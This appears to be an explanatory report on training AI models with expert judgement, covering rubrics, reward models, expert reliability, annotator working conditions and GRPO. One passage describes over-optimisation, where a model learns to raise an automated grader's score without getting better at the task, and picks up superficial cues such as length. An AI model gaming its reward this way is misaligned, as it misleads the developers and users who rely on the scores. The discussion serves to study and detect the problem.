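# Training AI Systems on Expert Judgement and Testing Them Against Expert Standards

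## How expert judgement trains an AI system

Developers train many AI systems partly on expert judgement, meaning specialists' assessments of work in their own field. For example, a physician marks what is wrong with a chatbot's reply to a patient, or a lawyer picks the better of two drafts of a clause. The developer then uses these assessments to change how the system behaves.

Most of the systems in this report are large language models, programs that produce text a fragment at a time. A model first learns to predict how text continues by training on an enormous collection of documents. It picks up a good deal of medical and legal knowledge, but no particular tendency to use it well, because the documents contain bad advice as well as good. To make the model favour careful answers over merely plausible ones, further training needs a training signal, the information that determines which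 outputs the model learns to produce more often.

### Tasks a program can check and tasks it cannot

For some tasks, a computer program can supply the training signal. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to mathematics and coding as the fields where this kind of training has worked best, because the check is automatic and the result is clear. Each check also takes very little computing, so a developer can run millions of them.

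A diagnosis, a contract or a research plan has no such test, so someone who knows the field has to read the work and judge it. Whether a clause protects a client may depend on how a court would read it in a dispute that never arises. It may take years to find out whether a research plan was good. A biopsy can sometimes show whether a diagnosis was right, but not whether the doctor explained the urgency properly or sent the patient to the right place.

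A single task often has some parts that a program can check and others that require expert judgement. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to turn a user's question into a better search query. A program could check whether the search then found a passage containing the answer, but deciding whether the new query kept the user's meaning required judgement. The team used both kinds of evidence. Anyone training a medical or legal system can divide the work in the same way, using software to check dose arithmetic or whether a cited statute exists, and leaving the rest to experts.

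### What an expert can hand over

Suppose a woman tells a health chatbot that her father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee since Monday. She asks whether she should worry. A good reply explains that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. It asks about warning signs such as black stools, tells her to ring his doctor or pharmacist today, and does not say he should stop the warfarin on his own. There are five ways a physician can teach a model to reply like this.

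| Form of judgement | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| Example | Writes the reply the daughter ought to receive, for the model to imitate |
| Label | Reads a reply from the model and marks it "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Ranking | Reads two or more replies and puts them in order |
| Rubric | Lists what a good reply must do, with a weight for each item: warns of bleeding (essential), asks about black stools (important), and so on |
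| Written criticism | Comments in words: "Right about the risk, but she still doesn't know whom to call" |

An example shows the model one good answer but nothing about the bad ones. Labels and rankings are quick to give, but they don't record the physician's reasons. If the better reply was also longer, the model may simply learn to write longer replies. Gunjal and colleagues list length and formatting among the superficial features that models tend to pick up when trained on preferences.

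A rubric lists the reasons for a judgement as criteria that a reply either meets or fails to meet, so anyone can see where the reply lost marks. Good rubrics are usually specific to the question. The criterion "The response contains correct information" fits every medical query and would not catch a reply that failed to ask about black stools. Written criticism can convey more than any other form of expert judgement, but it is the hardest to turn into a number.

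### Reward and the automated grader

A model can imitate examples directly, but to learn from the other kinds of judgement it usually needs a reward, which is a score that the training method, reinforcement learning, tries to raise. In a common version, the model writes several replies to the same question and each one gets a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write replies like those that scored below it. If every reply gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, which is one reason to prefer a graded judgement to a pass or fail.

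No physician could read every reply a model writes during training. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical questions and had the model write 16 replies to each, or about 320,000 replies in a single pass through the set. At two minutes a reply, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them.

Developers therefore replace the expert with an automated grader, meaning any model that judges another model's outputs. Two kinds matter most. The first, a reward model, is trained on many past expert judgements to predict the score or preference an expert would give. It returns a single number without reasons, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists that opacity among the main reasons researchers looked for alternatives. The second is a general-purpose language model that is given the rubric and asked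 which criteria the reply meets. In the warfarin case, it would mark the warning about bleeding as present and the question about black stools as missing, then total the weights accordingly.

With either kind, the model in training never meets the physician. It meets a stand-in, and it will learn whatever the stand-in rewards.

### The training and testing loop

The process is a loop. Experts judge a sample of work, a grader learns or applies their standard, and the model trains against the grader. Experts then test the trained model, and the standard is revised before the loop repeats.

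The Vanguard project shows most of these steps at a small scale. The team chose about 100 pairs, each made up of a question and a rewritten query, and included hits, misses and rewrites that only copied the question. Experts scored each pair 0, 1 or 2 on whether the documents the rewrite retrieved answered the question, and they explained their scores. Their explanations fell into four groups, which became the rubric's weighted criteria: whether the rewrite kept the user's meaning, whether it kept the important names and numbers, whether it became more specific, and whether it was cleanly written.

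Before any training, the team compared the grader's scores with expert labels that it had held back. This is the riskiest step for developers to skip, because an error in the grader recurs in every round of training. But the labels came from the same sample of about 100, which is small given that the grader went on to score eight attempts at each of some 79,000 questions, or more than 600,000 attempts in all.

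A high reward after training is little evidence that the model has become better at the task, because training is designed to raise the reward. The model may only have become better at getting high scores from the grader. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward keeps rising while quality, as experts would judge it, stops rising or falls. Detecting it requires an evaluator that took no part in the training. Bansal and colleagues measured the search results directly and had two other language models score the final answers without seeing the rubric. Both checks showed a modest gain. But the experts did not score the finished system, and the questions came from a public general-knowledge collection, so the project provides little evidence yet of how well the method would work on financial documents.

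In a fuller test, the experts return to compare the system's outputs with a reference standard, which is the verdict that testers agree to treat as correct, such as a panel's agreed diagnosis. If panel members disagree, they discuss the case or a senior colleague decides it, a process called adjudication.

The next step is to revise the criteria. Some stop being useful during training. For example, once every reply warns about bleeding, that item no longer separates a good reply from a poor one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that replace such items during training. Other criteria go out of date, as when a new guideline changes the advice on a drug. Drift is the general term for changes in the inputs, the system or the expert standard that make earlier test results out of date. Bansal and colleagues advise rechecking the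 rubric whenever the field, the document collection or the panel of experts changes. A change of panel is easy to overlook, but the new experts may well hold a different standard.

### Reliability and validity

This training can go as planned and still teach the system the wrong thing. Reliability is how far repeated judgements of the same item agree, whether they come from several experts or from one expert on different days. Validity is how far a judgement tracks what it is meant to measure, such as whether a treatment would help the patient. High reliability does not guarantee validity, as an example from heart medicine shows.

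People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death. In the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, though nobody had shown that this saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, and had recruited 2,309 patients by March 1989, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs could suppress the extra beats, but they also killed people. After one year, 95% of the patients on placebo were alive, compared with 90% of those taking encainide or flecainide, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, put the increase in deaths from disturbed heart rhythm at 3.6-fold.

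Suppose an automated grader had learned from cardiologists a few years earlier, with suppression of extra beats as its main criterion. The cardiologists would probably have agreed with one another, since extra beats are easy to count on a heart tracing. The grader would have matched their judgements closely and rewarded a model for recommending the fatal drugs. Counting deaths exposed the error, which no measure of agreement could have done.

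Experts can also agree because they copied each other. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care and found that from 1954 to 1988 a substantial share recommended putting babies to sleep on their front. Benjamin Spock's best-known manual recommended back sleeping in 1955 and front sleeping in 1956, partly on the theory that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Many other authors repeated the argument, though some never accepted it. By 1970 the pooled studies already showed about three times the odds of sudden death for front sleeping compared with back sleeping, and Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a proper review at that point might have prevented at least 50,000 deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia. Agreement among specialists who trained on the same textbook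 is weaker evidence than agreement among specialists who reached their views independently. Where real outcomes exist, a developer should test the experts' standard against them, however well the experts agree.

### From dictated rules to rubrics

Getting knowledge out of experts was a problem long before language models. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Stanford's MYCIN for infections, used if–then rules that engineers wrote after questioning specialists. This was slow, and the specialists' accounts did not always match what they did. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods, criticises builders for overvaluing textbooks and experts' own descriptions of how they solved problems. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues compared two sets of rules, one dictated by plant pathologists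 and one that a computer had worked out from several hundred cases the pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 cases, the dictated rules put the right disease first 71.8% of the time and the learned rules 97.6%. The dictated rules had the right disease on their shortlist in 96.9% of cases, which suggests that the pathologists had named the right symptoms but could not say exactly how much each should count. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) concluded that experts in general are better at giving examples of good decisions than at stating their knowledge as rules. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the website of the computer scientist Tom Gruber, gives the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts as the main reason why expert systems never became ubiquitous.

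Language models at first learned from verdicts. By 2022 developers were training chatbots on human rankings, with a reward model to generalise from them, and over the next two years automatic checks brought large gains in mathematics and code. For tasks with no automatic check, much of the effort since 2025 has gone into rubrics. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each, and similar collections exist for law and finance. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as a training reward rather than a test, but language models wrote most of theirs from reference answers because specialists' time is expensive. Buyers offered "expert rubrics" therefore have reason to ask who wrote them. Writing rubrics again requires specialists to put their standard into words, which the soybean pathologists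 did badly. It is easier now because a physician can write in plain English about a single question, and the criteria are needed only to recognise a good answer, not to produce one. Even so, the soybean result is a good reason to collect experts' verdicts on real answers along with their criteria, and to check whether the two agree.

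## Deciding which fields and which experts to rely on

A developer who pays for expert judgement assumes that the experts can tell good work from bad. This is true in some fields, but in others experts do little better than a well-read outsider, and they may be just as confident as experts whose judgement is reliable. The developer therefore has to decide which fields to rely on before choosing the experts.

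### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when professional intuition deserves trust. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying people whose intuition is very good, such as fire commanders. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

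One of their cases concerns nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and found a set of warning signs, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The other case is Kahneman's own experience as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure of them after learning this.

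Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for real skill. The situation must contain reliable clues to what is happening or will happen next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. For example, an infected newborn shows early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether she was right. By contrast, a field test and an interview probably contain few clues to how someone will behave in combat.

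The feedback also must not mislead the expert. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out. Milder cases are common in ordinary practice. For example, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for colds will see nearly every patient recover, and may wrongly conclude that the antibiotics work.

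Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions come from skill or guesswork, because both kinds feel the same to the person having them. Asking experts on a labelling form how sure they are may therefore yield less information than it seems to.

The two conditions apply to intuitive judgements, which come to mind without deliberate steps. Experts can also learn from feedback that other people received. A pharmacist who has never seen a patient bleed after combining warfarin and ibuprofen still knows the combination is dangerous because researchers have studied it. When a judgement rests on research in this way, the developer needs to check the research more than the expert's personal experience.

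### Fields where experts do well and badly

In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) points out that psychologists who criticised experts had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics. He reviewed the evidence by occupation, and Kahneman and Klein repeat his findings in their later joint work.

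| How experienced professionals performed | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Well | Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poorly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
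| Well on some tasks, poorly on others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

A soil sample stays the same while the judge examines it, and the next sample will be much like it. By contrast, a personnel selector has to predict how a stranger will behave over several years in a job that may change, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

The list is more than thirty years old, and job titles are also too coarse for a developer's purposes. Kahneman and Klein believe that most professionals belong in the bottom row. They call this "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may know whether a firm will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals and the people who hire them often can't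 tell where the professionals' skill ends.

It is best to assess an expert's reliability on each task, and sometimes on each criterion. A lawyer may be very good at noticing that a contract lacks a termination clause but poor at predicting what a court would award in a dispute. If a rubric contains both items, the reward will combine a sound judgement with a doubtful one, and readers of the total score won't be able to tell which is which.

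### Experts against formulas

The longest-running test of expert judgement compares it with calculation. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the facts.

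In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, and predictions made by equations. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The equations used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case.

In 2000, a much larger review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found the mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that 63 of the 136 studies favoured the formula, 65 found no real difference and 8 favoured the clinicians. The formula had some of its largest advantages in diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders, and in predicting suicide attempts and job turnover.

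Clinicians did about as well as the formulas in nearly half of the studies, and the formulas were often wrong too, so these results don't show that clinicians are incompetent. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas did better mainly because they could detect weak clues and apply them consistently, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Building a formula also requires a measurable outcome and a large set of similar cases, and the studies cover only tasks that have both, so they can't show how well a lawyer judges the drafting of a contract.

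One of the older experiments is especially relevant to automated graders. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The patients' actual diagnoses came from other sources. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's answers to predict what that clinician would say, without using the actual diagnoses. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they left out the clinicians' inconsistency.

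A reward model imitates experts much as Goldberg's equations did, so in principle it can be more consistent than the experts themselves. It will also reproduce every mistake that the experts consistently make. Goldberg's equations had an easier task, because their input was 11 numbers instead of free text and nobody was training another system to get high scores from them.

Developers should use outcomes where they exist. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where algorithms that use objective data have largely replaced loan officers' impressions, and decisions are faster and fairer. A team building a system to predict loan defaults or hospital readmissions should train it on what happened to past borrowers or patients. Experts can then judge the parts that have no recorded outcome, such as whether the system explains its prediction clearly.

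### Forecasts of politics and of AI

Political experts have had a harder test than most. From 1984 to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of contests in which experts predicted events and then waited to see what happened. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) calls this the first large-scale exercise of its kind. Tetlock's own summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, reports that 284 participants, including officials, professors and journalists, made 28,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

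Forecasters were often only slightly more accurate than chance. Kahneman and Klein conclude that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-range questions, and think the task was impossible because history depends on too many accidents. CXO Advisory, summarizing Tetlock's book, adds that experts overpredicted rare events even more than the amateurs did, and that overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media. A developer who recruits the best-known names in such a field may be selecting for overconfidence.

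Forecasts can be scored regularly when questions resolve sooner. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which most questions resolved between a month and a year later. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, and a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. Regular scoring also made it possible to identify "superforecasters", the people with the best records on geopolitical questions.

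Those records did not carry over well to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, were by his reckoning better than most, but they also underestimated progress.

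This looks like fractionated expertise again, where skill in one kind of question doesn't transfer to another. It is in some tension with Tetlock's earlier results, since CXO Advisory reports that his better forecasters also did well outside their own subjects. But Todd's evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. If AI progress speeds up, everyone who expected it to looks skilled on every question at once, so the whole period counts for little more than a single observation. Company leaders also know about their own unreleased products.

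Not every forecaster underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored AI 2027, a detailed scenario that predicted very rapid change. They found that progress on the measurable items ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in a July update. Like Todd, they were partly grading their own work. A developer who wants experts to judge research plans or technology forecasts should look for track records that cover several periods and more than one kind of question.

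### What to ask before paying for judgements

To apply this research, the developer should ask a few questions about each task separately. Do the experts learn how their cases turned out? An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with chest pain may never hear whether it was a heart attack. How soon and how clearly do they learn? A planner whose forecast proves wrong after ten years can usually find an excuse, and may have forgotten the original reasoning. Has anyone scored the experts against real outcomes, and did the experts do better than a simple alternative?

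Usually nobody has tested how accurately a field's experts judge the kind of case in question, but the developer can run a small test before committing to a large contract. The team collects perhaps 100 old cases with known outcomes, removes anything that reveals the outcome, and asks several experts to judge them. It then compares their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common result. If the experts don't predict outcomes more accurately than the rule, buying another 10,000 judgements of the same kind will mostly add noise to the training data.

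A bad result needn't end the project. Experts who can't predict an election can still say whether a briefing describes each party's position accurately and makes clear how uncertain the outcome is. The developer can keep those criteria and drop the forecast.

### Choosing the people

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise is real but appears only under particular conditions. Even in a field that meets those conditions, some practitioners are much better than others, and developers have three main ways to find the better ones.

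Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to check. A medical licence shows that someone completed the training and passed the examinations, perhaps a long time ago. Reputation among colleagues can be more informative. Kahneman and Klein note that field researchers usually identify experts by asking their peers, and this works for fire captains because other firefighters see how far the fire spread. It works badly where colleagues never see one another's results.

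In a qualifying test, candidates do a sample of the actual work before they join the project. This is closer to what the developer needs, since a good cardiologist may write poor rubrics. But it measures candidates only once, when they are trying hard and may be getting help.

The developer can keep testing experts throughout the project by hiding cases with known answers among the ordinary ones and scoring the experts' responses to them. This can catch fatigue and carelessness as well as lack of skill, but it takes many hidden questions to learn much about one person.

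Suppose the pass mark is 75%. One expert is right 80% of the time in the long run and another 70%. With 20 hidden questions, the better expert has about a 20% chance of failing and the weaker one about a 42% chance of passing. With 100 questions, those chances fall to roughly 9% and 16%. Each hidden question costs as much as a real one, so a developer with a small budget will identify the very bad performers but learn little about the rest. The developer can also use the scores to decide how much weight to give each expert's judgements.

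The source of the "known" answers matters even more than their number. Hidden questions measure whether an expert is right if the answers come from biopsies or later events, but only whether the expert agrees with a panel if the panel supplied the answers. In 1970, a paediatrician who correctly recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs could have failed a test based on the leading manuals. When several strong experts miss the same hidden question, the developer should recheck the answer before removing any of them.

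### Experts, crowd workers and language models

Specialists cost far more than crowd workers, so it is worth knowing what the extra money buys. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this on recognising whether a message is supportive, a task most people think they can do.

Three communication specialists, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, 50 from each. Each collection had its own rating questions, 21 in total across the four, such as how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave. The main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from early 2025.

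The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Across the 21 questions, the median between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between the language model and the experts' middle rating it was 0.60, and between the crowd and that same rating only 0.33. (The paper's discussion puts this last figure at 0.20, but its detailed results give 0.33.)

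The crowd was more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and crowd workers sometimes read a message in the opposite way. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it turned a particular person's trouble into something everyone has. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, and the other two saw encouragement to say more or a show of understanding. In one collection, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that were dismissive by the experts' median rating, but no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

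Crowd workers rating one collection received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings, but they still matched the experts less well than the experts matched each other. This was true even when they judged whether a reply tried to explore the person's feelings. Averaging several crowd ratings didn't close the gap either.

Several features of the design favour the experts and the model. The three experts are co-authors of the paper, and one had trained with another, so their agreement is not fully independent. The model saw example conversations with expert scores attached. Its agreement of 0.60 was measured against the middle of the three expert ratings, which is a steadier target than any single expert's rating. The model's agreement with the experts was only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, a question that matters for safety.

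The most awkward result for anyone paying for expert judgement comes from one collection in which the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. On six of its nine questions, their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median 0.33) than with the experts' (median 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the support-seekers may have inflated their scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it or rule it out. The experts were clearly more consistent in judging the text against a professional standard. If the aim is for people to feel understood, a developer should collect ratings from those people too.

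### The paid expert workforce in 2026

Most of the experts who train commercial models work through staffing platforms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the main ones. The recruits include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Rates can reach $150 an hour or more.

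Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, less than one hour's pay at the top rate, so many of them must be working short days or for much lower pay.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) gives the fullest account of the work itself. The Chinese-language feature, whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, identified as Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to automation. She answered an advertisement for copywriting paying $45 an hour or more, and an AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her about her CV. After receiving an offer, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software.

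Katya joined several hundred people writing questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed rubric, which took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. She liked the job. Nobody told her which company the data was for or how it would be used. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was cancelled. Her second project began with a briefing on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed up. A later project was much like the first, except that she also had to find questions the model couldn't answer, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

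Almost everyone interviewed said that a project's demands rose while its time limits and pay shrank. Managers replaced people who fell behind. Chris, a television writer, began reading the instructions with the time-tracking software off so that he would look faster, and he worked unpaid when a task overran. If managers base later time limits on records like his, the limits will be too short.

These are interviews with people who were willing to talk, and some projects are surely better run. But the conditions they describe affect the data as well as the workers. Someone who doesn't know whether an answer is meant for a patient or a pharmacist can't judge whether it is pitched at the right level. When new recruits replace experienced contractors halfway through a project, the standard may change. Contractors also get none of the feedback that builds skill, since they never find out whether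 the advice in a preferred answer would have helped anybody. Any skill they have comes from their earlier careers, and it may fade if they no longer practise.

A buyer can ask the platform for an anonymous worker number, the version of the instructions and the time limit with every judgement. The buyer can then at least see whether ratings shifted when the workers or the time limit changed.

The platforms' most serious quality problem is that experts can get a chatbot to do the work. All the data companies forbid this, because they are selling human expertise, and their employees told 凤凰网 that they constantly struggle to filter out machine-written material. One retail specialist wrote tasks meant to defeat a model. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a task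 so they would fail it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, had the chatbot rewrite it to sound more human.

We can't judge from one worker's account how common this is, but it shows how easily a person can get round two obvious defences. A worker can switch off monitoring software, and can get past a check on writing style by having a chatbot revise the style first. The damage is worst in rubrics and written criticism. If a chatbot wrote the criteria, the buyer has paid specialist rates for a language model's idea of good work, and the model in training will learn that idea as if it were an expert's.

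Hidden questions are a better defence if current chatbots get them wrong and competent specialists get them right. An annotator who keeps giving the chatbots' wrong answer is probably copying it. The developer has to replace these questions as new models appear. It can also ask experts in a live conversation to explain a few criteria from their rubrics, which is hard for someone who didn't write them. Longer time limits would help too, since the retail specialist turned to the chatbots only after her limit had been cut by more than half.

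## Recording expert judgement and turning it into a reward

After finding reliable experts, a developer has to decide what form of judgement to ask them for. Each form captures only part of what the experts know, and some take more of their time than others.

### Examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers written by experts. The training program works through each answer one fragment at a time, making the model more likely to produce the fragment the expert wrote next.

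Imitation gives every fragment of an expert's answer the same importance. In "ring his pharmacist today", "today" may matter most to the patient, but it counts no more than "his". Imitation also doesn't teach the model which other answers would have been just as good. And examples take experts a long time to write, as the contractors in the previous section found.

Imitation did badly in two recent medical tests. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 others. The version trained to imitate expert answers scored lowest, at 20.4%, while the versions trained with rubrics scored between 32.0% and 35.9%. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.1 the physicians' criteria for 3,000 HealthBench questions and had it write three answers to each. A small model trained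 to imitate these answers improved from 41.3% to about 52% on the same questions, but made no lasting progress on 2,000 new ones.

One reason may be that experts' answers often fall short of experts' criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the benchmark's own physician-written rubrics. A physician who can list fifteen things a reply should cover might still write a short reply that covers six. Training on rubrics also makes it easier to do well on a test scored by rubric, so these results don't show that the physicians' answers were bad. Developers still use examples at the start of training, because scoring a model's replies teaches it little until some of them are worth rewarding.

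### Rankings and the Bradley–Terry formula

Developers usually convert experts' rankings into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often experts will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

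Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

To build a reward model, the developer takes a language model and changes its last step so that it produces a single number instead of text. For each pair of replies, the training program computes two scores, uses the formula to convert them into a probability for the expert's choice, and adjusts the model to raise that probability. Suppose the model gives the preferred reply 0.2 and the rejected one 1.2. The expert's choice then has a probability of only 27%, so the program pushes the first score up and the second down. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score replies that no expert has read. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves.

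Only the differences between scores have meaning, since adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A developer can therefore use a reward model fitted this way to pick the best of several replies, but not to judge whether that reply is good enough to send to a patient.

The formula also treats agreement as a measure of how much better one answer is. If every physician prefers a tidy reply to a rambling one and a safe dose to a fatal one, both results are unanimous, so nothing in the formula makes the gap between the doses larger than the gap between the replies. A developer who needs the size of the gap has to measure it separately, for example by asking how serious the worse answer's faults are.

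*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings with rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. A language model answered each task at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. For some tasks the lawyers compared answers in pairs, and for others they scored each answer with a rubric. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often, 66.9% of the time against 54.2% for the rubrics, where guessing would give 50%.

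Length may explain much of the lawyers' success in picking the better answers. Those answers were usually longer, so the team ran 300 further comparisons that reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. Yang and colleagues point out that this needn't be a bias, because careful legal analysis often takes more words.

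The comparison also put the rubrics at a disadvantage. The team created the quality levels by telling the model how much depth, precision and nuance to aim for, but the rubrics came from an older collection and also awarded points for other things. In about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, the better and worse answers got the same points. The study shows that these rubrics missed differences the lawyers could see, but better rubrics might have caught more.

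Each comparison is quick, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Ten paintings make 45 pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged paintings singly and in pairs, and a typical judgement took under a minute either way, but the pairs took about 108 of the project's 115 hours.

### Rubrics as a weighted sum

A program turns a rubric into a reward by adding up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. A simple label such as "safe" works like a rubric with one criterion.

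Shan and Shao give the general formula, in which the reward is the sum of each criterion's weight multiplied by its score. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, use a version that allows negative weights for mistakes:

Reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Take the daughter's question about warfarin and ibuprofen again. The table scores two replies with invented weights.

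| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding | +4 | Met | Met |
| Tells her to ring his doctor or pharmacist today | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about warning signs such as black stools | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Advises no more ibuprofen for now | +1 | Met | Met |
| Says he should stop the warfarin on his own | −5 | Not met | Met |
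| Total points | | 8 | 2 |
| Reward (points divided by 10) | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Without the last criterion, Reply B would earn 0.7 and look almost as good as Reply A. With it, Reply B still gets a positive reward, because its good points outweigh the dangerous advice. If nothing should make up for that advice, the developer can set that criterion's weight to −10, so that no reply containing the advice can score above zero.

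Negative criteria are easy to get wrong. One example chemistry rubric from Gunjal and colleagues gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that the answer must not make a certain false assumption. A program that simply added up the weights of the criteria an answer met would take a point away from answers that avoided the mistake. This did no harm in their experiments, because they phrased such criteria positively and replaced the printed weights with fixed positive ones. But it is still worth scoring, for each negative criterion, one answer that makes the mistake, to check that the reward goes down.

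A rubric leaves out anything the expert didn't think to list. A lawyer may find a brief unpersuasive without being able to say which criterion it fails.

### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

Several of the projects in this section train their models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. This is the method outlined earlier, which compares each reply's reward with the average for its group. It expresses the comparison as a number called the advantage:

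Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

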